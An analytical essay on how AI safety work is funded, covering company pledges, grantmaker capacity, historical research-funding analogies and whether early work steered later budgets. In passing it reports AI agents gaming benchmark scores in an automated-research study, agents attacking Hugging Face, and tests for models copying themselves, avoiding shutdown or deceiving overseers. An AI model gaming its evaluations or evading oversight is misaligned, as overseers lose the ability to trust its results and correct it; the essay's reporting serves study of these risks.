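| Nvidia, October 2026: $250m of computing over five years | Too early to judge |

Companies seem to deliver fixed sums for funds with outside recipients more reliably than they keep internal promises. Such a fund announces its grants, so people notice if the money is missing. Few people can see how a company divides its computing power, and keeping an internal promise may delay a product. This pattern comes from only a handful of cases, and the fixed sums were all small compared with the companies' research budgets.

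Companies changed their pledges to pause partly because of competition. The Future of Life Institute reports that some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic did so in the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities. Yet OpenAI paused some of its training that summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the incident was a better guide than the pledge to what the company would do.

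### Work that neither is likely to buy

Governments rarely pay people to lobby them, and companies mostly pay for lobbying that suits their business. The Future of Life Institute's panel found a gap at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI between leaders' reassuring public statements and the companies' positions on legislation. Advocacy for stricter rules therefore depends on donors. In early 2026 Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications to defend the country's safety institutions. It also gave about $300,000 to Future Matters, which coordinates some 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. Founders Pledge argued that political support for AISI was weakening and that defending an institution costs far less than rebuilding it. Within months the government promised AISI another £120 million. The campaign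 may have helped, but the summer's incidents probably did much more, so donors have reason to be cautious about predictions that a particular institution is about to lose its funding.

Treaty verification means checking that countries and companies keep to an agreed limit on AI development. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they could support slowing down or pausing, but only if competitors in several countries stopped on identical and verifiable terms. Someone would have to develop the means of verifying those terms, but a single company has little reason to pay for a system that would restrict it along with everyone else, and a government may not see the need before it has decided to negotiate. The nuclear precedent is fairly encouraging, because the US defence research agency ARPA began Project Vela, a large programme for detecting nuclear tests, in 1959, a year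 after test-ban talks opened. Governments may pay for AI verification too, but perhaps only once talks are under way, which could be late if the technology takes years to develop.

There are early signs of interest in "AI verification", meaning ways to check that AI systems comply with rules and standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan suggested using Britain's experience in chip design to develop it. Some of that technology might also help check compliance with a treaty, for example if it could show what a data centre was running. The government hasn't said how much it would spend on the idea. The investor Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million towards a Survival and Flourishing Fund prize for the first AI companies to arrange inspections of one another.

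Long-shot alignment research looks for methods that would work on systems far beyond today's, and most of it will probably fail. A company that pays for it gets nothing to sell for years, and its competitors can use any published result. A public body can fund some of it, as the Alignment Project might, but officials have to defend the projects that fail. Specialist donors' grants can be very small. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Large foundations can also fund this research, as Coefficient Giving did with $10 million for an institute of mathematicians. A donor judging whether a problem is neglected should therefore count foundation money as well as company and government spending.

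Research on AI welfare examines whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and what people would owe them if so. A company that sells access to a model could lose a great deal if the findings led to limits on how customers may use it, and governments have no obvious security reason to fund the work. Manifund lists AI welfare among the priorities of the foundation Macroscopic, and Longview Philanthropy has had a private fund for digital minds, although the fund no longer has a working web page. Anthropic is a clear exception among companies. In 2025 it announced a research programme on the welfare of its models. But the field would be fragile if it relied on one company's interest, especially since that company has a stake in the findings.

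The same conflict of interest is much stronger when the work scrutinises the funders. Companies pay for or permit some outside assessment, but they can usually set its terms. The Future of Life Institute's panel criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company. Governments also depend on the companies they examine. AISI tests models with the developers' consent. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with AISI until American testing was complete. Britain has since regained access, but another £120 million wouldn't have helped AISI test those models while it couldn't obtain them.

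People also move between government and AI companies. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, praising the British laboratory on behalf of Anthropic, which supports it with credits. This is not improper, but it makes independent funding more useful for checking whether such partnerships serve the public.

Some foundations try to protect their independence. Astralis takes no money from governments, major AI companies or the companies' employees. By default, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, its main donors' foundation, give away their stakes in AI and biosecurity companies so that they don't profit from the policies Coefficient funds. The expected gifts from Anthropic's staff will make independence harder to protect across the field. A group that investigates Anthropic may find that many of the largest new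 donors own Anthropic shares.

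## How fast a growing field can turn money into useful work

Even money meant for the right problem achieves nothing until someone finds a project, hires people and gives them time to work. If budgets grow faster than a field's ability to do these things, some of the money will sit unspent and some will pay for work that achieves little.

Suppose AI safety groups can make good use of $2 billion this year, and funders will offer them $10 billion in 2030. The groups will be able to use all of it if they can grow by 50% a year without getting worse, but only about $4.9 billion if they can grow by 25% a year.

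In the slower case, only half of the 2030 budget turns into research, so later money dilutes present direct work less than it would if the whole budget did. An extra dollar in 2030 is worth almost nothing, because money is no longer scarce. But an extra $1 million of capacity today grows to $2.4 million by 2030 if the new group grows as fast as the rest, which is a good reason to spend sooner. The effect on the value of steering later money is mixed. Advice about where the $10 billion should go is wasted if nobody can do the work, but a donor who helps set up a group that can do it also steers some of the money.

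### Too few people to give the money away

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI teams told job applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. They said that when they hire one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year. In September, Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on its impact.

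Manifund lists expected giving and staff numbers for 13 funders, which gives a rough check on these figures.

| Funder | Staff working on AI safety | Expected 2026 giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 3 | $83m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | $40m |
| Coefficient Giving | 75 | $13m |
| Longview Philanthropy | 18 | $11m |
| Macroscopic | 11 | $9m |
| Astralis Foundation | 12 | $8m |
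| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 10 | $6m |
| All 13 funders | 140 | $13m |

Coefficient's staff count of 75 is Manifund's estimate, made up of 43 people on AI teams and a share of the staff in operations, communications and partnerships. Dividing $1 billion by only the 43 people on AI teams gives $23 million each, still less than the figure in the hiring notice. That figure may be higher because several people can work on the same grant and each count it in full, and because employers have reason to be optimistic when recruiting. A high figure in the table can mean that a funder is short of staff, or only that it makes a few very large grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is low partly because its ten staff mostly run the process, while twelve part-time recommenders choose the grants.

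If the money would otherwise be spent a year later, a grantmaker's contribution is the benefit of spending it sooner. If a dollar given this year does 1.3 times as much good as one given next year, moving $30 million a year earlier is worth about as much as adding $7 million to this year's grants. That is far less than $30 million, but still many times a grantmaker's salary.

One reader of the hiring notice doubted that there was a real shortage of grantmakers. He named five established groups that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary grantmakers who allocate millions after a month or two of work. Coefficient replied that the new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps in the field, planning organisations to fill them and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than judging applications.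 If both are right, money can reach established groups quickly, and the shortage of grantmakers mainly holds back new ones.

Coefficient has also found ways to grant more money per staff member. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute came 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous alignment research. This is its largest AI safety grant so far and about a sixth of what it expects to commit this year. Large grants like this save grantmakers' time, but Resolution still has to find researchers to do the work.

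The Survival and Flourishing Fund had more trouble with its enlarged 2026 round. Applications closed on 22 April and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September. It recommended 115 grants averaging $549,000, up from 88 averaging $390,000 in 2025. The fund had expected to give $2 million to $4 million through one of its three tracks, but recommended $31 million. On 9 September Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, wrote that it had caused confusion and delayed decisions, and that some applications the evaluators wanted to fund had not gone through. The size of the round probably wasn't the only cause, because the fund also asked outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. Such disputes can take a long time to resolve however many staff a funder has.

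Other funders have been slow too. By 1 November, Schmidt Sciences had not announced any awards from two funding calls with decisions due in the summer. Its website also didn't list a successor to Michael Belinsky, who had left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. Hiring a grantmaker from another funder doesn't increase the number of grantmakers in the field.

Some small projects that reviewers like still lack full funding, but together they could use only a tiny part of a billion-dollar budget. A $1 million round by grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed at Manifund, drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the round funded 33. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding another 58 would have cost less than $2 million.

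### Too few founders

In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (lukeprog, 2025) thought that perhaps most of the activities that would help had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders weren't receiving promising applications. Coefficient responded with a public call for founders in September 2026. Its *Project Tailwind* describes talented people as the bottleneck and offers a bounty for referring a successful founder. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three grant sizes.

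| Tier | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | Testing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2m to $20m | Launching and expanding an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20m to over $200m | Starting with an exceptional team, or expanding a proven organisation |

A founder who received a pre-seed grant at the end of 2026 and used the full pre-seed and seed periods would finish the seed stage between spring 2029 and summer 2031. Some of the expected large budgets will have arrived by then. Founders can go faster, since a team that makes good progress can apply for seed funding after three months, and a very strong team could start with a scale grant.

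It is too early to say how many organisations the call will produce. Coefficient especially hopes to attract people who now work at leading AI companies. If a founder leaves a company's safety team, the company loses a safety researcher, so the field gains less than it would from a founder who had been making models more capable.

### When the US government doubled medical research funding

Between 1998 and 2003 the yearly budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) examined what happened next, because Congress seemed likely to give other sciences a similar increase. Adjusted for the rising cost of biomedical research, spending grew by 66% in five years. Growth then stopped, and by 2007 the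 budget had lost 10.9% of its real value.

Much of the new money went into larger grants. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of awards for new proposals rose by 30%, while the average award rose by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000 (not adjusted for inflation). Laboratories hired many more postdocs (researchers with doctorates on temporary contracts), but the number of scientists leading laboratories barely changed.

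When the growth ended, NIH cut the number of new awards by a fifth. Scientists sent in more proposals to improve their chances, and the success rate fell from 24% in 2003 to 16% in 2006. This left them less time for research and for reviewing one another's proposals. AI safety funders could face the same problem sooner, because applicants can now use AI to write proposals. Coefficient already filters out submissions to its founders' call that appear to be AI-generated.

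Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that doubling the NIH budget raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing, but no faster than before, and the share of American scientific papers that were in biology and medicine did not rise. They also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one and found that winning made only a small difference to how much they published.

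This evidence has large gaps. Nobody knows how many papers would have appeared without the doubling, and a count of papers doesn't show whether their quality improved. Jacob and Lefgren's data cover 1980 to 2000, mostly before the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen conclude only that the figures are consistent with a slower increase having achieved more.

Their explanation starts from how a research workforce grows:

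K_t = I_t + (1 − δ) × K_{t−1}

Here K_t is the number of researchers in year t, I_t is the number of newly trained ones, and δ is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 5% leave each year, and funders want 2,000. To grow by 200 a year for five years, the field has to take in 250 new researchers in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it reaches 2,000, it needs only 100 a year to replace those who leave, so two thirds of the places for newcomers disappear even though nobody has cut the budget. If the same growth takes ten years, intake peaks at 195 and about half the places disappear.

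This is a risk for AI safety because funders are now paying people to change careers. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact offers up to $200,000 to someone moving into AI safety or biosecurity. If funding levels off in 2029, the field could stop growing just as many of these people finish training. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that universities put part of each grant into a reserve to support researchers when growth ends. Multi-year grants give AI safety groups some of the same protection.

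Fast growth also disrupts a group's existing work, and the disruption probably rises faster than the number of people hired. Suppose that adding n people in a year loses a group c × n² person-years of work, and that a group of 20 wants to reach 60. If it hires all 40 at once, it has 240 person-years of labour over the next four years, minus 1,600c. If it hires 10 a year, it has 180 person-years, minus 400c. Hiring all 40 at once is better only if doing so loses less than 80 person-years, or two for each new person. If only the next two years count, the limit falls to about 57 person-years, because the group has less time to make up the lost work.

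When a deadline is close, a donor therefore has good reason to fund a group's growth early, so that the group can grow gradually instead of hiring everyone at once. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of their study published in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better. In this example, it is better when new people can start useful work quickly without taking much of their colleagues' time.

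### When money raises pay instead of output

A larger budget can also go towards paying the same researchers more. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) compared US government research spending with survey data on scientists' pay and found that spending raised pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields, because few new people could enter those fields quickly. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high.

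Between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001) reports that Goolsbee's estimates imply this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), Goolsbee found no such gains for civil, mining, industrial or chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This difference makes it more likely that the spending caused the rises.

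Romer points out that if researchers are the only cost, spending equals their number times their average pay, E = N × w. To extend this to a much larger budget, suppose N rises in proportion to w^e, where e measures how readily people enter the field when pay goes up. Then N rises in proportion to E^(e/(1+e)).

| Value of e | Number of researchers after a tenfold rise in budget | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
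| 0 (nobody new enters) | Unchanged | 10 times as high |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as many | 4.6 times as high |
| 1 | 3.2 times as many | 3.2 times as high |
| 3 | 5.6 times as many | 1.8 times as high |

If every researcher produces the same amount, e = 1 implies that a year's output rises with the square root of spending, as assumed earlier.

For AI safety, e is probably higher than it was for physics in the 1980s, because the field is small compared with the rest of machine learning and an experienced engineer can switch without another degree. BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year. Goolsbee worried that government money draws scientists away from private firms, but donors who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome that if those scientists had been making models more capable. Senior people are harder to find. Coefficient's staff said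 they can hire only so many early-career people before they need more experienced managers.

Over several years, more people can train for a field, and many of them come from abroad. According to Romer, American universities awarded about 4,500 science and engineering doctorates to foreign citizens in 1986 and about 9,000 in 1995, while the number awarded to US citizens rose only from about 8,000 to 10,000. Much of the increase in postdocs during the NIH doubling also came from people born abroad. A government that funds AI safety generously but makes it hard for foreign researchers to get visas may therefore raise salaries without getting much more work done.

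### Buying research from AI systems

This assumes that research needs people. If AI systems can do it, a funder in 2030 could buy more research without waiting for new researchers to train, and building up organisations now would be less valuable. Romer considered a similar objection about laboratory equipment, but thought it weak because American universities spent only 5 to 7% of their research budgets on equipment and most of the money on salaries. AI safety research already spends a far larger share of its budget on computing, which can now also do some of the researchers' work.

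*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, Anthropic) tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users and obeying hidden instructions. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one processor, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, using what the other agents had learned. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

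On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

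An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours each cost about $130, and one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the processors for training the models. At those rates, $1 million would pay for 250,000 agent-hours or fewer than 7,000 human hours.

The comparison was unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while each person submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference in a more telling comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. For problems like these, a shortage of people with good ideas may not matter much.

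The agents also did well on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. The trained model scored 65% in automated safety tests, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the tests covered only the ten behaviours the agent was trying to improve, and nobody checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

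The greatest limit is that the agents need something to measure, and a failure that nobody has seen yet has no benchmark. Other failures may appear only when an AI system works for days on one task, so an experiment that took half an hour in this study could take weeks. Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the narrower later title is more accurate. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. The monitors caught this cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that agents more determined to get high scores could manipulate the tests themselves.

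Work that still needs people could therefore limit total research output. If AI systems can do a share *a* of the research at negligible cost and the number of researchers stays the same, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *a*) times its old level. If 60% of the research is automated, the limit is 2.5 times. For a tenfold budget to produce ten times as much research with the same number of researchers, AI systems would have to do 90% of the work.

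The effect on the value of present work depends on the problem. A donor who pays a small team to train flattery out of today's models is buying work that companies can already get very cheaply from AI agents, as later funders will. Funding good tests of a danger that nobody can yet measure would instead make that cheap labour useful. One benchmark is unlikely to be enough, because agents that trained against only one found methods that did not carry over to others. Building several varied tests for each danger, and checking that they measure what they are meant to, is slow, so having them ready would help a government with a large budget for AI agents in 2030.

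## Whether early work has directed later budgets in practice

Some early attempts to steer later budgets are old enough to check. It is usually easy to see whether the money went where early researchers wanted, but much harder to tell whether it would have gone there anyway.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, set up a team to test whether AI models could copy themselves, acquire money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. The team tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model before their release and later became the independent organisation METR. Apollo Research, founded in 2023, developed tests for whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Each group probably spent no more than a few million dollars in its first two years.

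The influence of METR's founders is easy to trace. In September 2023 they proposed that companies say in advance which test results would make them pause or add safeguards. Anthropic published such a policy the same month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The British taskforce that became AISI named METR's team among its first partners. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety at the American institute now called CAISI.

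Both governments would have tested AI models anyway. Security officials would have worried about hacking and biological weapons without prompting from a nonprofit, and OpenAI had already hired outside experts to probe GPT-4 for such dangers. A ministry would have been less likely to think of buying tests for self-copying and deception. The small groups probably changed part of what governments and companies test, and got that part started at least a year earlier.

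This is worth much less than AISI's whole budget, but it could still be a good return. If AISI spends a tenth of its £66 million a year on tests that build on these groups' work, and would otherwise have started those tests two years later, then the early work redirected about £13 million ($18 million). That is several times what the work probably cost. Any effect on company spending would add to this.

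### Training programmes

MATS, a 12-week research programme in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. It reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security. More than 200 are at organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI, METR and Apollo, though MATS does not say how many work for government bodies. About 10% have co-founded a company or research group in the field.

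Some MATS graduates influence public spending. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* features Joseph Bloom, who heads AISI's Model Transparency team. Bloom says the team tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is also a graduate, and MATS quotes him saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. If he is right, MATS also deserves part of the credit for Apollo's tests.

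The placement figures probably overstate what the training achieved. An analysis of survey data, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, found that 50 to 80% or more of respondents in each cohort worked at AI safety organisations, but warned that engaged graduates are more likely to answer. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A stronger CV can win a graduate a job that another good candidate would otherwise have filled, and the employer then gains only to the extent that the graduate is better. UK AISI also had plenty of other places to recruit from, and its *The Alignment Project* says it has hired over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

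MATS has trained 446 people. If each place cost $50,000, which is an assumption, the total was about $22 million. Suppose 80% of the 446 now work on safety and 60% would have done so without the programme. MATS then added 89 people to the field, at about $250,000 each. If 75% would have done so anyway, it added 22 people, at about $1 million each. Following up applicants who narrowly missed a place, as Jacob and Lefgren did with applicants for medical research grants, would show whether 60% or 75% is closer to the truth.

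### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's fund for outside alignment research is the clearest recent case, because AISI published a detailed agenda before choosing any projects. The agenda appeared on 1 August 2025, two days after the fund launched. AISI's staff seem to have written most of it, with help from outside researchers. The opening post lists no individual authors, but AISI explains there that some topics are more detailed because its own teams or their collaborators had worked on them.

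The section on AI control, *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025), does name its authors. They include Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research. Redwood introduced the term "AI control" in a December 2023 paper. Less than two years later, control was one of the fund's two goals, and Shlegeris was on its advisory board. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* also refers applicants to lists of research ideas from Redwood, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

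Another part of the agenda goes back to a 2018 paper in which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue about a question and a human picks the winner, in the hope that honest answers are easier to defend than false ones. Irving later became chief scientist at UK AISI. In May 2025 AISI described an alignment agenda that started with debate and broke it into smaller problems for specialists in other fields to solve. Many of the Alignment Project's questions are about debate and related methods.

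The agenda also directed money from other funders. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, is a partner in the fund, and its call for proposals, *Fonds d'alignement demande de propositions* (2025), lists the same research areas, from cryptography to cognitive science. OpenAI's £5.6 million went through AISI's process. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the company said its money would not influence how AISI selects projects.

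The grants broadly match the agenda. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. One grant went to a team of economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Another went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who advises the fund on its direction. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the proposals, so Bengio may have had no say in that grant, but the same few people appear as early researchers, advisers and recipients.

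Some of the money would probably have gone to alignment research anyway. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding, and OpenAI had announced research grants in 2023. But a fund designed by people with other backgrounds would probably have paid for different work. Redwood's work on control and a three-author paper on debate visibly affected what the fund asked for, though there is much less evidence that they made it larger.

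The effect may not last. In February 2026 DSIT promised a second round for that summer, but by August UK AISI had said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It still expected to offer other academic grants. So far the agenda has directed one round of £27 million. Irving continues to influence funding as the leader of Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

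### Ethics and safety budgets in other sciences

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and cost about $3 billion, is the best-known example of a reserved share. In 1988 James Watson, the new head of NIH's genome office, announced at a press conference that the project would pay for research on its own ethical and social effects. The share was about 3% at first, and a 1993 law raised it to at least 5% of NIH's spending on the project. NIH's genome institute still reserves at least 5% of its research grants for such work.

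Watson's announcement cost almost nothing, while 3 to 5% of the project's $3 billion budget is $90 million to $150 million. The link between the announcement and the spending is unusually direct because he had the authority to make the promise. Some money would probably have gone to ethics without him, since members of Congress, including Al Gore, were also pressing the project about the misuse of genetic information. But they might not have insisted on a fixed percentage, which made the ethics budget grow whenever the main budget did.

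A secure budget didn't guarantee quick results. Congress banned most genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers only in 2008, five years after the project ended. Critics complained that the programme funded scholars who had no clear way to influence policy.

The people who make a field famous don't always control its budget. K. Eric Drexler helped to create public interest in nanotechnology. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised the idea of machines that build things atom by atom, and warned of machines that could copy themselves out of control. But when the US National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2001, with about $464 million for its first year, the money went to other people's research, mostly in materials science, chemistry and electronics.

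Safety research on ordinary nanomaterials did better, after a slow start. In 2005 the Pew Charitable Trusts gave about $3 million to set up the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a small group in Washington. The government said it was spending about $39 million a year on nanotechnology's health and environmental risks, but the group reviewed the projects and judged only $11 million of that highly relevant. Government auditors later found a similar but smaller problem in the 2006 figures, where 22 of 119 projects were not mainly about risk. Many of the 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards.

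By 2010 the government was reporting around $90 million a year for this research, about $50 million more than in 2005. The Royal Society had also called for more research in 2004, and the chemicals company DuPont and the charity Environmental Defense did so together in 2005. But if the group caused just a tenth of the increase, it brought in $5 million a year, which would have exceeded Pew's $3 million within a year.

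American biodefence is closer to what AI safety donors expect, because a shock suddenly released a great deal of money. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. By Ari Schuler's 2004 count, federal funding for civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005. Think tanks did not cause this increase.

Early biodefence work affected what the US government was ready to buy. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a small biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. The next year, he and his colleagues called for an emergency stockpile of at least 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine. In 2000 the government ordered 40 million doses. In November 2001 it ordered another 155 million for $428 million from the company that already held the contract, and put Henderson in charge of a new office for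 public health emergencies.

President Clinton had been worried about biological attacks since 1998, so the government might well have ordered some vaccine without Henderson, and almost certainly would have after the anthrax letters. Already having a contract and a manufacturer probably saved months. Similarly, AISI already existed when the British government announced its package in 2026.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

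Early work has a lasting effect on a field only if people find it hard to change direction afterwards. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers measured how hard this is for biomedical scientists. NIH sometimes invites proposals on a topic it has chosen, and scientists have to decide whether the money is worth departing from their usual work. Myers used these decisions to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction.

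ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* describes Myers's data, which run from 2002 to 2009. Myers compared the words in scientists' published abstracts with the words in each call for proposals. The more terms they shared, the closer the call was to the scientist's existing work. He then looked at which scientists applied to which calls. Scientists are more likely to apply when a call is close to their work, when it offers more money and when they expect fewer competitors. If a scientist is equally likely to apply for a small grant close to their work and a large grant further from it, the difference in money is how much extra funding it takes to draw them that much further away. His model also accounted for scientists choosing partly by guessing who else will apply.

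Getting scientists to change direction was expensive. The 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of about $330,000. Myers called a move of this size a small change in the character of the work. The published version also concludes that switching costs are large.

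This can make early work either more valuable or more harmful. Suppose a ministry in 2030 wants 100 research groups to study how to detect deception in AI systems. At Myers's starting figure, the groups would cost $33 million a year if they already did similar work, and $133 million if their work were one standard deviation away. A donor who had started them on the right topic would save the ministry $100 million a year. If the donor had started them on the wrong one, the ministry would have to find that extra $100 million or, more likely, keep paying for the wrong research.

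Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, raised the same worry about science in general. He knew of no grant that pays scientists only to change their laboratory's focus, because funders almost always expect research in return. If changing is expensive and nobody pays for it, scientists may stay with topics that are easy to fund but not especially useful. Still, Myers found that more productive scientists applied for the targeted grants, and this may have more than made up for the extra expense.

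Biodefence after 2001 shows that a funder with enough money can move a field quickly. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter objecting to NIH's new priorities. By their count, the number of grants for work on a handful of likely biological weapons had risen from 33 in the five years before 2001 to 497 in about the four years after, while grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen. The shift began while NIH's total budget was still doubling, which made it easier to pay for. If AI safety budgets grow as fast, early donors' choices may not shape the field for long.

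Changing direction is probably easier in AI safety than in biomedicine. An engineer who works on language models can start a different project without new laboratory animals or equipment, and AI agents can switch topics with almost no effort. The Alignment Project also tried to reduce how much researchers had to change, by letting specialists in complexity theory, economics and other established subjects contribute without leaving their fields. Irving (2025) told mathematicians in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that drawing in such experts, including people new to safety, was a central aim. The 800 applications suggest that many were willing, though some would have come from people already working on alignment.

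### The attempts that failed

All these cases except Drexler's are well known partly because they had results. People write histories of organisations that changed a budget, and donors repeat those stories. Advisers whom ministers ignored leave little record, so a list of famous cases makes steering look more reliable than it is.

In AI safety, MIRI's early research agenda did not direct later funding as MIRI had hoped. MIRI published the agenda, on the mathematical foundations of reasoning and decision-making, in 2014 and spent tens of millions of dollars over the following decade. In early 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and the large funders of 2026 support little work of the kind the agenda proposed. Some of MIRI's early warnings about AI may have influenced people who now run companies and institutes.

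The cost of Redwood's success with AI control also includes the cost of its other work. Between 2021 and 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $25 million. During that time, Redwood tried to train a model never to write stories in which someone gets hurt, and then developed a method for checking explanations of how models work. Neither project was nearly as influential as its work on control. A donor in 2021 who wanted to fund a group that would have a similar success would have had to pay for all three projects, and for other groups that never succeeded.

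Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt to steer a later budget costs $1 million, and that a successful attempt makes a $50 million budget 20% more effective, which is worth $10 million.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Value per dollar spent, if no success would have happened anyway | Value per dollar spent, if half would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (the impression from famous cases) | $10 | $5 |
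| 1 in 5 | $2 | $1 |
| 1 in 20 | $0.50 | $0.25 |

Someone who studies only the successes will see a return of ten to one, even if donors as a whole are losing money. The figures also leave out attempts that made a budget worse.

There is an opposite bias, though it is probably weaker. Officials may take an idea from a report without crediting it, and politicians have good reason to present a new programme as the government's own. Some attempts that look like failures will therefore have had effects that nobody recorded.

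A better test would start with a complete list of attempts, drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed. One such list is the 37 AI safety projects that the Future of Life Institute chose from nearly 300 applications in 2015 and funded with about $7 million. Someone could check how many of the 37 topics later attracted large budgets, and compare them with topics from proposals that narrowly missed out. The Alignment Project will allow a similar comparison in a few years, because AISI turned down 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist.
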